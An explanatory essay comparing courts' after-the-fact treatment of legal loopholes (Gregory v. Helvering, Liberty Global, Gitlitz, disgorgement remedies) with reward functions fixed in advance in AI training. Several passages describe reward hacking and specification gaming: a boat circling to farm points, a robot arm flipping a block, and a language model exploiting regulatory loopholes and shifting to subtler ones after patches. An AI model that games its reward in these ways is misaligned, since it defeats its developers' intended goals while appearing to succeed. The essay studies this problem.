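# Courts that interpret the law after the fact, compared with training rewards fixed in advance

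## What a reward fixes in advance and what a court decides afterwards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task set by the developer. A rule or program called the reward function gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Since no number captures everything a developer wants, training sometimes produces a system that scores well but does the job badly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they often explain it as finding a loophole in the reward, much as a company might arrange its affairs to fit the words of a tax statute while defeating the statute's purpose.

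Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that regulations are "structurally similar to reward functions", since both set measurable thresholds and leave much of the intent unstated. To test this, they took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed by amendment, removed the amendments, and trained a language model to score well under the old text. They did not tell the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies exploited 61.25 percent of those the amendments had closed. An equal number of answers from the model without this training exploited 53.75 percent, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The schemes were also public knowledge, and the model may have read about them before.

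Whenever the model found a loophole, the software wrote a patch, a sentence closing that loophole, and added it to the rules for the next round. This is roughly what a legislature does. The patch did not change the reward already given for the strategy that prompted it. No part of the set-up acted as a court, which examines past conduct, asks what the existing words meant, and may hold that they never allowed it.

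### The score and the goal behind it

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the standard example of reward hacking, a boat race, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course, but they earn points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress. The researchers used these points as the reward because they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained agent steered its boat in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

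In the boat race, the points were the proxy reward, the score that training used. The true reward, which the designers wanted the score to measure, was finishing quickly and ahead of the others. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases like this one, where the behaviour is valid under the scoring rules and the rules are at fault, from cases where the reward is reasonable and the system exploits a bug in its environment, though the boundary is fuzzy. Legal loopholes belong to the first group, because a tax planner who uses one also stays within the rules.

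Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. In words, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. For the version in symbols, call a system's whole way of choosing actions its policy, π, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that the policy can expect under the proxy and under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

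J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If π is a boat that finishes the race and π′ is the boat in the lagoon, then moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, which fits the definition.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy reward while lowering the owner's total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, by 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen by 2 to 1.

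Safe proxies of this kind no longer exist once the system may also randomise. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if the system may pick a policy at random at the start and then stick with it. Suppose two rewards never conflict, and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, and the system can play the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π scores the same as one of these mixtures on the proxy, with λ = α, and the same as one of them on the true reward, with λ = β. If α and β differed, the rewards would conflict, because a mixture halfway between those two would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other. So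 α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

This is a worst-case result. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. For a comparison with law, though, it matters more that the definition does not involve time. Both rewards are fixed orderings, and nobody revises J₁ after seeing π′. A court would see π′ first and then decide what J₁(π′) is. That decision might bring the proxy into line with J₂ or make it differ from J₂ in a new way.

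AI researchers make such decisions too, informally. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of systems that met their objective as written but not as intended. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues compare this with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and was pivotal in a game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways of satisfying a specification, and they concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the kind designers welcome from the kind they regret. The score doesn't separate them, because both behaviours earn reward, but a person who looks at the result afterwards can usually tell which kind it is, one case at a time.

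### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding late

A legislature enacts a statute mostly for conduct that has not happened yet. A case begins when somebody (a tax authority, a prosecutor, an injured neighbour) brings particular conduct before a court. The court establishes what happened, decides what the statute means for those facts and orders a result. The court can rule against someone who complied with the statute's wording, as the US Supreme Court did in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a case about a corporate reorganisation carried out to avoid tax.

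How much a court has left to decide depends on how the law is drafted. "Drive under 90 km/h" is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, located the difference in timing. A rule gets its content ex ante, before people act, and a standard gets it ex post, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. A speed limit takes a lot of work to make well, because someone has to study roads and accidents before anyone drives. "Drive reasonably" takes little work to enact, but drivers then have to work out what it demands of them, and courts have to do the same each time they apply it. A rule therefore makes sense where the same conduct recurs constantly, because the work of defining it is done once. Where situations are rare and varied, a standard avoids the work of studying cases that never come up.

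Kaplow adds that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect its content than the content of a standard that a court will spell out only after they have acted. This is a drawback of deciding late, even when the court decides well.

This account explains why training uses something like a rule. A training run applies the reward function an enormous number of times, and a hearing for each attempt would be impractical. Kaplow also distinguishes timing from complexity. A reward function may be three lines of code or a large neural network trained on human ratings, but the network's complexity does not make it a standard. Although it computes each score after the attempt, the mapping from attempts to scores was fixed beforehand. Developers do sometimes change the reward during training, and to that extent they act more like a court.

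### The worker and the vase

Contracts offer a closer parallel than speed limits, because a contract, like a reward, specifies what one party will get for doing what another party wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and a court could not verify some of the events that matter. The designer of a reward function faces much the same obstacles, so the paper treats misspecified rewards as normal rather than as engineering lapses.

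Their main example comes from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward counts only boxes. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no clause about vases, would walk around it. Her contract includes more than its written terms because courts and custom supply implied ones, and she expects breaking the vase to lead to a deduction from her wages, a lost job, a bad reputation or embarrassment. The implied terms also depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, she may rightly knock the vase over without anyone having to write that exception into the contract.

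Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, extends the reasoning to statutes. Legislators cannot predict every circumstance in which their bills will apply, just as designers cannot list every situation an AI system will meet. Legal standards let people apply shared expectations to new situations, and a court opinion can ultimately settle disagreements.

Parties to a contract sometimes deliberately leave a term open because they expect an adjudicator with better information to fill it in later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include this in a table that matches reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for misspecified rewards. The contract entry is "Planned completion by third party in event of dispute", and the matching reward entry is "Planned completion by third party".

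That parallel is weaker than it looks. The third party to a contract is typically a court, which follows a procedure and can make someone pay damages. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a designer who postpones decisions about the reward until more information is available, and they leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions. They also say that externally imposed penalties such as damages "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They propose a system that predicts which actions a community would judge wrongful and counts the predicted judgment as a loss, as the worker does before any judge hears a case about the vase.

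The vase is an easy case, however, because the worker gains almost nothing by breaking it, perhaps a few seconds per box. A tax planner can gain a lot, and he too predicts how courts will rule, with professional help. He can use that skill to work out exactly how close he can get to what a court would forbid.

### Four questions about the two systems

Suppose people sailed the boat race as a regatta whose printed rules promised prize money for each target hit. One skipper spends the afternoon circling in the lagoon, hitting targets, and the organisers pay him and then sue to get the money back. The table compares the court that hears their claim with the reward function that scored the original boat.

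| | Reward function in training | Court |
|---|---|---|
| When does the criterion get its content? | Before the attempt | Partly before, in the text; the rest after the conduct |
| On what evidence does the verdict rest? | The quantities the designer chose to measure | Whatever the parties bring and the court admits |
| Who decides? | The designer, through a program that scores every attempt | A judge who did not write the text, in the cases that someone brings |
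| Can the verdict undo the gain? | A revised reward changes later scores only | The court can order repayment, and sometimes more |

Courts and training rewards differ in timing by degree, because a court can decide what a rule means after the fact but does not always do so. The printed rules constrain the judge too, and a judge who follows the ordinary meaning of the words may well find that the skipper earned his money.

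The difference in evidence seems harder to remove. The boat in the lagoon was on fire and facing the wrong way, but neither fact affected its score, because the score did not measure them. A court could consider facts that nobody had listed in advance as relevant. It could hear about the fire and the boat's direction, as well as how regattas usually run, what the organisers announced on the morning of the race, and whether the skipper had boasted the night before that he would never leave the lagoon.

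Training has one clear advantage over courts in that the reward function scores every attempt, while a court sees only the conduct that somebody notices and can afford to litigate. AI development can also have a later evaluator. The OpenAI researchers who watched the circling boat judged it a failure by a criterion that was not in the reward, which was an after-the-fact judgement about purpose. But they had chosen the game's score as the reward themselves, and they stood outside the training loop, so their verdict could change the boat's behaviour only if they altered the training and ran it again.

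"Gain" has two different meanings in the last row. The skipper's gain is money, which a court can order him to return. Points are worth nothing to a boat in a video game, and the nearest thing to a gain is the change that high scores made in the system. Developers can erase that change by discarding the system, which is a harsher remedy than any civil court has. But the skipper can also think ahead and steer for the finish in the first place if he expects to lose the lawsuit. A system like the boat learns from the rewards it receives during training, so a verdict has no effect on it unless it is turned into one of those rewards.

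So it is not obvious that rewards lack a later evaluator. One does seem to be missing in the vase example, but in the boat example the evaluator seems to have been there all along, with no way for its verdict to change the behaviour. It is also unclear whether such an evaluator removes loopholes or only moves them. Liu and colleagues found that each of their patches redirected the model's search towards subtler loopholes, but those patches were rules rewritten before the next attempt. A court might avoid this pattern because it can condemn a scheme without having foreseen it. But people might also learn to exploit the court by studying the judge instead of the text.

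## How a court reads a statute once the conduct is known

American courts trace their power to look past formal compliance with a tax statute to a dispute over Evelyn Gregory's 1928 tax return. Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which owned 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities that it could sell at a large profit. If United had sold those shares itself, it would have owed tax on the profit, and Gregory would have owed a surtax when United paid her the money as a dividend.

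Gregory instead set up a new Delaware company, the Averill Corporation, on 18 September 1928. On 20 September (the 21st by the Supreme Court's account) United transferred its Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and handed her the Monitor shares, its only assets. She sold them the same day for $133,333.33. She subtracted $57,325.45, part of what she had paid for her United stock, and reported the remaining $76,007.88 as a capital gain.

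The Revenue Act of 1928 allowed a shareholder to receive stock without immediate tax if a company distributed it "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". The act defined a reorganization to include a corporation's transfer of all or part of its assets to another corporation, if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and United's only stockholder then controlled Averill, so the transaction met every element of the definition.

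The Commissioner of Internal Revenue ignored Averill, treated the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend from United, and claimed another $10,678.16 in tax.

### Three readings of the same six days

Gregory won the first hearing, before the Board of Tax Appeals. Steenhagen (1932), in *Gregory v. Commissioner*, reasoned for the Board that Averill was a real corporation, however short its life, because it had issued shares, held the Monitor stock and distributed it. He said that Congress had set out in detail how to tax such dealings and had not let the Commissioner recognise a corporation in one case and ignore it in another. He concluded that judges should read a statute this detailed as "a literal expression of the taxing policy" and fill only small gaps. He added that the same rules might favour the government in the next case.

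The Commissioner appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Hand (1934) ruled for the Commissioner but accepted much of the Board's reasoning. He wrote that anyone may arrange his affairs to keep his taxes low, and that if Gregory had done what Congress meant by a reorganization, it would not matter that she did it purely to avoid tax. But he also held that facts can match the dictionary definition of each term in a statute and still fall outside it, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. Hand therefore asked what the provision was for. People in business sometimes need to divide or combine their companies, and Congress did not want to tax them on a reshuffle that left their money in the enterprise. The provision therefore covered only reshuffles done for the sake of the business,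 and Gregory's had nothing to do with any business.

Hand also rejected the Commissioner's account of the facts. Averill had existed, the shares had changed hands, and "all these steps were real"; their only defect was that they were not a reorganization in the statute's sense.

The Supreme Court ended the dispute on 7 January 1935 in *Gregory v. Helvering*. It too set the tax motive aside and asked whether Gregory had done "the thing which the statute intended". The statute's definition of a reorganization covered "a transfer" of assets, without qualification. The Court decided the case by reading into that definition a phrase about a plan of reorganization from the neighbouring subsection. It added that the plan had to be one for reorganizing corporate business, a condition Congress had not written. It then found that the transaction was a way of conveying shares to Gregory, "masquerading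 as a corporate reorganization".

This method depends on a view of what the law would normally require, which people can dispute. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, a later article on Hand's opinion, Polito argues that the decision rested on an assumption that the tax system normally taxes corporate earnings twice, in the company and again in the investor's hands. A reader who doubts that assumption has less reason to see Gregory's plan as an abuse. In reward-hacking terms, a judge who rules by purpose cannot observe the true reward directly either, so he makes his own estimate of it from the text, the committee reports and the rest of the statute.

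### Facts, words and general doctrines

In the Gregory litigation, courts found two ways to rule against a person who had complied with a statute's text, and later courts developed a third from the case.

A court can recharacterise the facts by keeping the statute's meaning as it was and denying that the events were what the taxpayer called them. Lawyers call this approach substance over form. The Commissioner tried it when he treated Averill as a nullity. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court refused an interest deduction because it found that the supposed loans were a façade.

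A court can instead accept the facts and interpret the statute's words according to their purpose, as Hand did. This has wider consequences than recharacterisation, because the narrower meaning of "reorganization" then applies to every later taxpayer.

A court can also accept the facts and agree that the provision's words ordinarily cover them, but still deny the benefit under a general doctrine outside the provision. Such a doctrine applies to schemes under many sections of a code, including sections written after judges first stated it.

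Different legal approaches would have different effects on the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it. The arm was rewarded for the height of the block's underside. Recharacterising the facts would not help, because the underside really was high. A judge who interpreted the rule by its purpose could hold that "height" meant height gained by stacking. A general doctrine would cancel the reward, in any task, for movements that served no purpose except raising the score.

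### The economic substance test

Congress put a doctrine of this general kind into the Internal Revenue Code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Judges had developed it over the decades since Gregory's case under the name of economic substance. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

1. apart from federal income tax, it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way; and
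2. apart from federal income tax, the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

A transaction that fails either condition does not get the tax benefit. Congress did not define when the doctrine is relevant, and told courts to decide this as if it had never enacted the section.

The latest appellate application is the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company, planned to sell its interest in a Belgian business, Telenet, to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. A 2017 tax act gave American companies a deduction for dividends from foreign subsidiaries. The act also taxed many of those subsidiaries' earnings as they arose, and Congress meant the deduction only for earnings exempt from that tax. But the tax applied only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of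 its tax year.

Liberty Global's staff and advisers saw that earnings could escape both rules. The law treated the gain on selling a subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings. Over four days in December 2018, the group moved shares and debts among related companies, and changed the legal form of one of them, until Telenet had $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes. Liberty Global completed the sale on 28 December. Because Telenet had no American shareholder on 31 December, the new earnings escaped the tax. They also exceeded the $2.4 billion gain, so Liberty Global could treat the entire gain as a dividend and deduct it.

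The government first tried to close this gap with a regulation, which the Treasury issued in 2019 and applied retroactively from the start of 2018. Before they finalised the plan, Liberty Global's executives had heard that the regulation might be retroactive. The company complied at first, then filed an amended return and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. A district court struck the regulation down because the Treasury had issued it without inviting public comment. The government then had to rely on the economic substance doctrine, and the court accepted it. This is the closest a real case comes to the contrast with Liu and colleagues' patches, because the regulation was a patch that failed, and the court's later ruling did not depend on it.

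In the district court, Liberty Global had admitted that the first three of its four steps neither changed its economic position in a meaningful way nor served a substantial non-tax purpose. On appeal it tried to argue that parts of those steps did have economic substance, but the Tenth Circuit held it to its admissions. Its main remaining argument was that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant to a plan that followed the code's mechanics. Two of the three judges rejected this, holding that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the provisions mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". They affirmed the district court, which had disregarded the first three steps, and without those steps the $2.4 billion was taxable. Some of the steps might have been ordinary business transactions on their own, but the majority judged the plan as a whole because it reasoned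 that if a few ordinary steps conferred immunity, planners would soon add them to every scheme.

The decision is strong authority on the law but weaker evidence of what courts can find out, because Liberty Global had conceded the economic facts and did not argue on appeal that Congress had intended the result. The case would have been much harder for the judges if the company had contested both points.

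Other judges also define relevance differently. The Tax Court held in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) that a court must decide relevance as a separate question before applying the two conditions. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* describes *Patel* and the Tenth Circuit's Liberty Global decision as partially at odds, though the government won both. Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to reconsider, but only three of its 12 full-time judges wanted to, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026).

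### Paying a competitor to stay away

In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court closed a gap between patent law and antitrust law. Solvay Pharmaceuticals sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel on which it held a patent. A 1984 statute encourages makers of cheaper generic drugs to challenge weak patents, and Actavis and other companies did so, claiming that Solvay's patent was invalid or that their products did not infringe it. Solvay sued them, and the parties settled in 2006. The terms looked odd for a lawsuit because Solvay, the plaintiff, agreed to pay the challengers, who agreed to stay off the market until 2015. Two of them were to get $12 million and $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years.

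The companies said the money was for marketing and other services. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, alleged that the services were worth little and that Solvay was sharing its monopoly profits with the firms that threatened them. The lower courts dismissed the complaint. A valid patent would have let Solvay exclude these competitors until the patent expired, and the settlement let them enter the market 65 months earlier, so it appeared to restrict competition less than the patent did.

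The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that the patent's term could not settle whether the agreement was lawful, because the patent might have been invalid and given Solvay no right to exclude anyone. A large payment without a good explanation might even indicate that Solvay doubted its patent. The majority did not ban such settlements, and it declined the Commission's request to presume them unlawful. It sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the agreement's effects on competition and the companies' reasons for it. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought that a company acting within the scope of its patent was acting lawfully, and that the ruling would discourage settlements.

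The Court reached this result in *Actavis* without overriding any statutory wording. American antitrust statutes prohibit restraints of trade and unfair methods of competition in very broad terms, which courts have filled in case by case for more than a century. Kaplow calls such laws standards, and Congress did not try to settle their content in advance. The Court only had to decide that the settlement was not exempt from a standard that already applied to agreements between competitors, whereas the judges in Gregory's case had to add a condition to a detailed definition.

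### When the words decide

Courts do not always depart from a statute's wording to avoid a bad result. David Gitlitz and his partner each owned half of a small company whose profits and losses counted as their own for tax purposes. Shareholders in such a company can deduct its losses only up to their basis, which is roughly what they have invested in it plus profits they have already reported. They can deduct further losses only when their basis rises. In 1991 the company was insolvent and had about $2 million of debt discharged. Discharged debt usually counts as income, but the tax code excludes it when the debtor is insolvent. The two men argued that the discharged debt was still an item of the company's income and therefore raised each man's basis by about $1 million, although nobody paid tax on it. They then used the higher basis to deduct old losses.

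The taxpayers therefore gained twice, because the discharged debt went untaxed and also let them deduct losses they had not themselves paid for. In *Gitlitz v. Commissioner* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for them by eight votes to one. The majority held that the code's plain text allowed both benefits, and that it therefore did not need to address the objection that this was a double windfall. Justice Breyer, dissenting, found the text open to either reading and preferred the one that closed the loophole. Congress changed the rule in 2002 for later discharges, but the amendment did not undo the taxpayers' victory. Similarly, a patch in Liu and colleagues' software left the earlier reward in place.

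*Varian Medical Systems v. Commissioner* (2024) is a similar case under the same 2017 act that Liberty Global used. The Tax Court allowed a medical device company to deduct certain amounts that the law treated as dividends from its foreign subsidiaries. Congress had excluded these amounts from the deduction, but for companies whose tax year differed from the calendar year, the exclusion took effect later than the deduction. The Treasury had tried to close this gap by regulation, but the court held that a regulation could not override the dates in the statute. Law360's *Liberty Global v. United States* reports that the government later told the Tenth Circuit the ruling did not support Liberty Global's refund.

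Courts seem readier to step in when a taxpayer has staged empty transactions to manufacture the facts a statute calls for, as Gregory and Liberty Global did. Varian, by contrast, got a windfall because of how the text applied to its unusual tax year, and Gitlitz's company really was insolvent and had its debt discharged. This difference does not explain every decision. In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a plan that moved money into a tax-free retirement account through a company with no economic substance. Congress had created that type of company to reduce exporters' taxes. It may never have foreseen the combination with a retirement account, but the court held that such an oversight made no difference.

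Judge Eid, dissenting in *Liberty Global*, used *Summa Holdings* to make the textualist argument that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of the enacted words and leave any corrections to the legislature. She also argued that Congress uses the tax code to encourage investment, treat people fairly and keep tax collection simple, as well as to raise revenue. Some provisions reward behaviour that makes no economic sense before tax, and others let a business choose its legal classification freely. A judge who asks whether Congress intended a benefit may therefore find conflicting intentions, and the enacted words are the compromise among them.

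She also objected to the power the majority's test gives officials, calling it a "blank check" for the government to attack any transaction it dislikes. When the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, she added in a dissent for three judges that the test leaves taxpayers without the clarity they need. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* similarly argues that many innocent decisions have some tax motive and that the tax authority should not make up the law as it goes along.

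Eid accepted the result in Gregory's case, as a ruling on whether a supposed reorganization was one in fact, so her argument is not a defence of pure literalism. In her view, courts may look for economic substance when a provision uses a term that depends on economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". The date on which a company sells a subsidiary is not such a term. She pointed out that the government would have taxed Telenet's new earnings if Liberty Global had still owned the business on 31 December, and asked how the same earnings could be artificial on the 28th.

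That is her best point, but the majority's reasoning holds even if the earnings were real. It needed only the admitted fact that the steps producing them had no purpose except tax, together with a deduction that Congress had designed for a different situation. The majority also had a textual argument of its own, because section 7701(o) refers to a judicial doctrine that courts had long applied to transactions complying with the code's literal terms. A House committee report on the legislation explained that rules alone cannot prescribe the right outcome for every transaction somebody might devise. A textualist who takes section 7701(o) seriously has to accept some departure from literal compliance elsewhere in the code. Eid accepted some, but she and the majority disagreed about how much.

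### Limits on surprise

Hand acknowledged that the exact point in Gregory's case had not come up before. She learned what "reorganization" meant more than five years after she acted, but neither Hand nor the Supreme Court treated this as a reason to spare her the tax.

In criminal law, by contrast, the US Constitution bars ex post facto laws, which include laws that make an act criminal after someone has done it or increase the punishment afterwards. The Supreme Court has confined this ban to criminal law since 1798, which is one reason the Treasury could try to apply a tax regulation back to January 2018. Under a separate principle called lenity, a court that cannot resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute by the usual methods must choose the reading that favours the defendant. Due process also requires fair notice, meaning people must have a reasonable chance to know what the law forbids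 before they act.

The constitutional ban on ex post facto laws restrains legislatures, so it left open whether judges could achieve the same result by interpretation. *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) addressed that question. In 1960, two Black students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore that refused to serve Black customers there. Nobody had told them not to enter, but they stayed after a manager asked them to leave, and the police arrested them. The state's trespass statute prohibited entering another person's land after notice not to enter. South Carolina's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the statute to cover people who enter lawfully and then refuse to leave, an interpretation it first adopted after the sit-in.

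The US Supreme Court reversed. It held that a court violates due process when it expands a criminal statute in a way nobody could have foreseen and applies the new reading to earlier conduct, because this works just like an ex post facto law. The test is whether the law gave warning before the conduct took place. The students had read the statute correctly, and the state court changed its meaning afterward.

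If courts had applied the same protection to Gregory, she would have had a respectable argument, since the Board of Tax Appeals had read the statute exactly as she did. Liberty Global would have had a weak one, because by 2018 courts had been disregarding empty tax transactions for more than 80 years and Congress had written the doctrine into the code. A general doctrine surprises people less as it ages, even if its limits stay vague. Critics still have a point about that vagueness, particularly because Congress attached a penalty that good faith does not excuse.

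The comparison with reward functions usually assumes that a court can reject any clever attempt to satisfy a statute's wording while defeating its purpose. American tax law comes fairly close to this for transactions that people construct only to obtain a tax benefit, though *Summa Holdings* shows that there are exceptions even there. Antitrust law also comes close, because Congress left the content of its main prohibitions to the courts. The assumption is much weaker where a detailed statute gives someone a windfall on genuine facts, as in *Gitlitz* and *Varian*. It is nearly backwards in criminal law, where a person who finds a real gap in a prohibition can usually rely on it until the legislature acts, and the courts are supposed to protect him when he does. Someone also chose to litigate each of these disputes to a published judgment, so they show what courts can do with a loophole but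 not how often they do it.

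## What remedies do to a gain already made

Liberty Global had paid the tax and was suing to get it back, so the government already had the money when the company lost in the Tenth Circuit. More often, the person who used a loophole still holds the gain when the court rules, and how much losing costs them depends on the remedy.

### What a losing defendant pays

Suppose a company makes 100 from a scheme that costs somebody else 40, and a court rules against it. If the court awards damages, the company pays 40 for the loss it caused and keeps 60. If the court orders disgorgement, the company gives up its profit and keeps nothing.

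In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States used a 1936 Kentucky case to illustrate the contrast. A man ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but the Kentucky court still ordered the tour operator to give him a third of the profits.

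The legislature sets the scale for fines, and a fine need not match the gain or the harm. In tax cases, the taxpayer owes the tax he avoided, with interest, and often a penalty. For a transaction that fails the economic substance test, the penalty is 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. An injunction orders the company to stop, which prevents future gains but does not take back the 100 it already made.

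### Disgorgement in US securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, could at first ask courts only for injunctions. In the 1970s it began persuading lower courts to order disgorgement too, on the theory that a court that could grant an injunction could add other relief to it. Congress let the SEC seek money penalties in 1990 but still did not mention disgorgement. Over time, courts began sending disgorged money to the Treasury and often ordered defendants to pay more than they had gained.

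In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the SEC argued that no time limit applied to disgorgement claims. The Supreme Court held that disgorgement had become a penalty, so the SEC had five years to bring a claim. The Court did not decide whether courts had the power to order disgorgement at all. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), it held that they did, under a 2002 statute allowing "equitable relief", but that they could take only the defendant's net profits and had to award the money for the victims. Six months later, Congress wrote disgorgement into the securities statute, with a time limit of five or ten years depending on the violation.

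*Sripetch* concerned who counts as a victim. The SEC accused Ongkaruck Sripetch of fraud involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of the schemes, he and his associates bought cheap shares, promoted them and sold when the price rose. He agreed that a court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for over $4.1 million, he objected that it had not shown that investors lost money. On 4 June 2026 the justices unanimously ruled against him. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that when a wrongdoer has profited and the victim is no poorer, a court must either take the profit or let the wrongdoer keep it, and that courts have traditionally taken it.

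The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over ‘disgorgement’ power* (2026) reports that Sripetch must repay over $3 million. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC’s Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026) reports the SEC's figure of $6.6 million for the schemes' illicit profits. Sripetch did not necessarily keep the difference, because he had associates and a court can take only his own net profits. He also received a 21-month prison sentence in a separate criminal case.

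Campbell, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement, But Leaves Questions*, stress how much the decision left unresolved. The justices did not decide whether the newer statute lets the government keep the money, or what happens when distributing it to investors isn't feasible. Justice Thomas, concurring, would give defendants a jury trial. *Sripetch* makes disgorgement easier to obtain but does not make the orders larger. The Court repeated that equity, the body of law the remedy comes from, does not enforce penalties. To get more than the profit, the SEC has to seek a separate penalty.

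### When taking back the gain deters

A short calculation shows how much this limit matters. Let g be the gain, d the chance that somebody challenges the conduct, q the chance that the court then rules against the actor, and m the multiple of the gain that the court takes. With probability d × q the actor ends up with g − mg, and otherwise he keeps g. His expected payoff is therefore

(1 − dq) × g + dq × (g − mg) = g − d × q × m × g.

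If an actor has a gain of 100, a 0.5 chance of being challenged and a 0.6 chance of losing a challenge, the actor loses in 30 percent of cases. Disgorgement alone (m = 1) then leaves an expected payoff of 70. The table applies the same odds to the other remedies, ignoring interest and legal costs.

| Remedy | Payment after losing | Left after losing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | 0 | 100 | 100 |
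| Damages for a loss of 40 | 40 | 60 | 88 |
| Disgorgement | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Back tax and 20 percent penalty | 120 | −20 | 64 |
| Back tax and 40 percent penalty | 140 | −40 | 58 |
| Disgorgement and a fine of 100 | 200 | −100 | 40 |

Damages rank low here only because the harm is small. If the scheme had cost its victims 400, the expected payoff under damages would be −20.

Disgorgement returns an actor who loses in court to where he started, so he is no worse off for trying the scheme. If g is the gain, d the chance of a challenge, and q the chance that he loses once challenged, his expected payoff is g × (1 − dq), which is positive unless challenge and loss are both certain. If each has a 90 percent chance, he can expect to keep 19 of a gain of 100.

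Real schemes also cost money to set up and defend, and they can damage a reputation. If those costs come to 20, disgorgement deters a scheme once dq passes 0.8. Taking back the gain deters cheap schemes only when challenge and loss are nearly certain, and expensive ones at a somewhat lower probability. The formula also leaves out the profit an actor can make by holding the money for years before repaying it.

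### Multiplying the penalty

The expected payoff reaches zero when m = 1/(dq), which is about 3.3 in the example. Polinsky and Shavell gave the general argument for such a multiplier in *Punitive Damages* (1998). They argued that if people who cause harm sometimes escape liability, those held liable should pay the harm divided by the chance of being held liable, so a company held liable in one case out of four should pay four times the harm. They multiplied the harm because they wanted companies to bear the full cost of their conduct and to continue it when the benefits exceed that cost. Multiplying the gain instead makes the conduct pointless whatever its benefits, which suits a loophole only if the conduct has no benefits worth keeping.

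Courts would struggle to set the right multiple, because they see only the cases that reach them and have to guess how many do not. If a judge estimated dq at 0.5 when it was really 0.3, she would take twice the gain and leave the actor an expected payoff of 40. A large multiple also increases the benefit of hiding. Cutting the chance of challenge from 0.5 to 0.1 saves the actor an expected 24 under plain disgorgement, but 80 when the court takes 3.3 times the gain.

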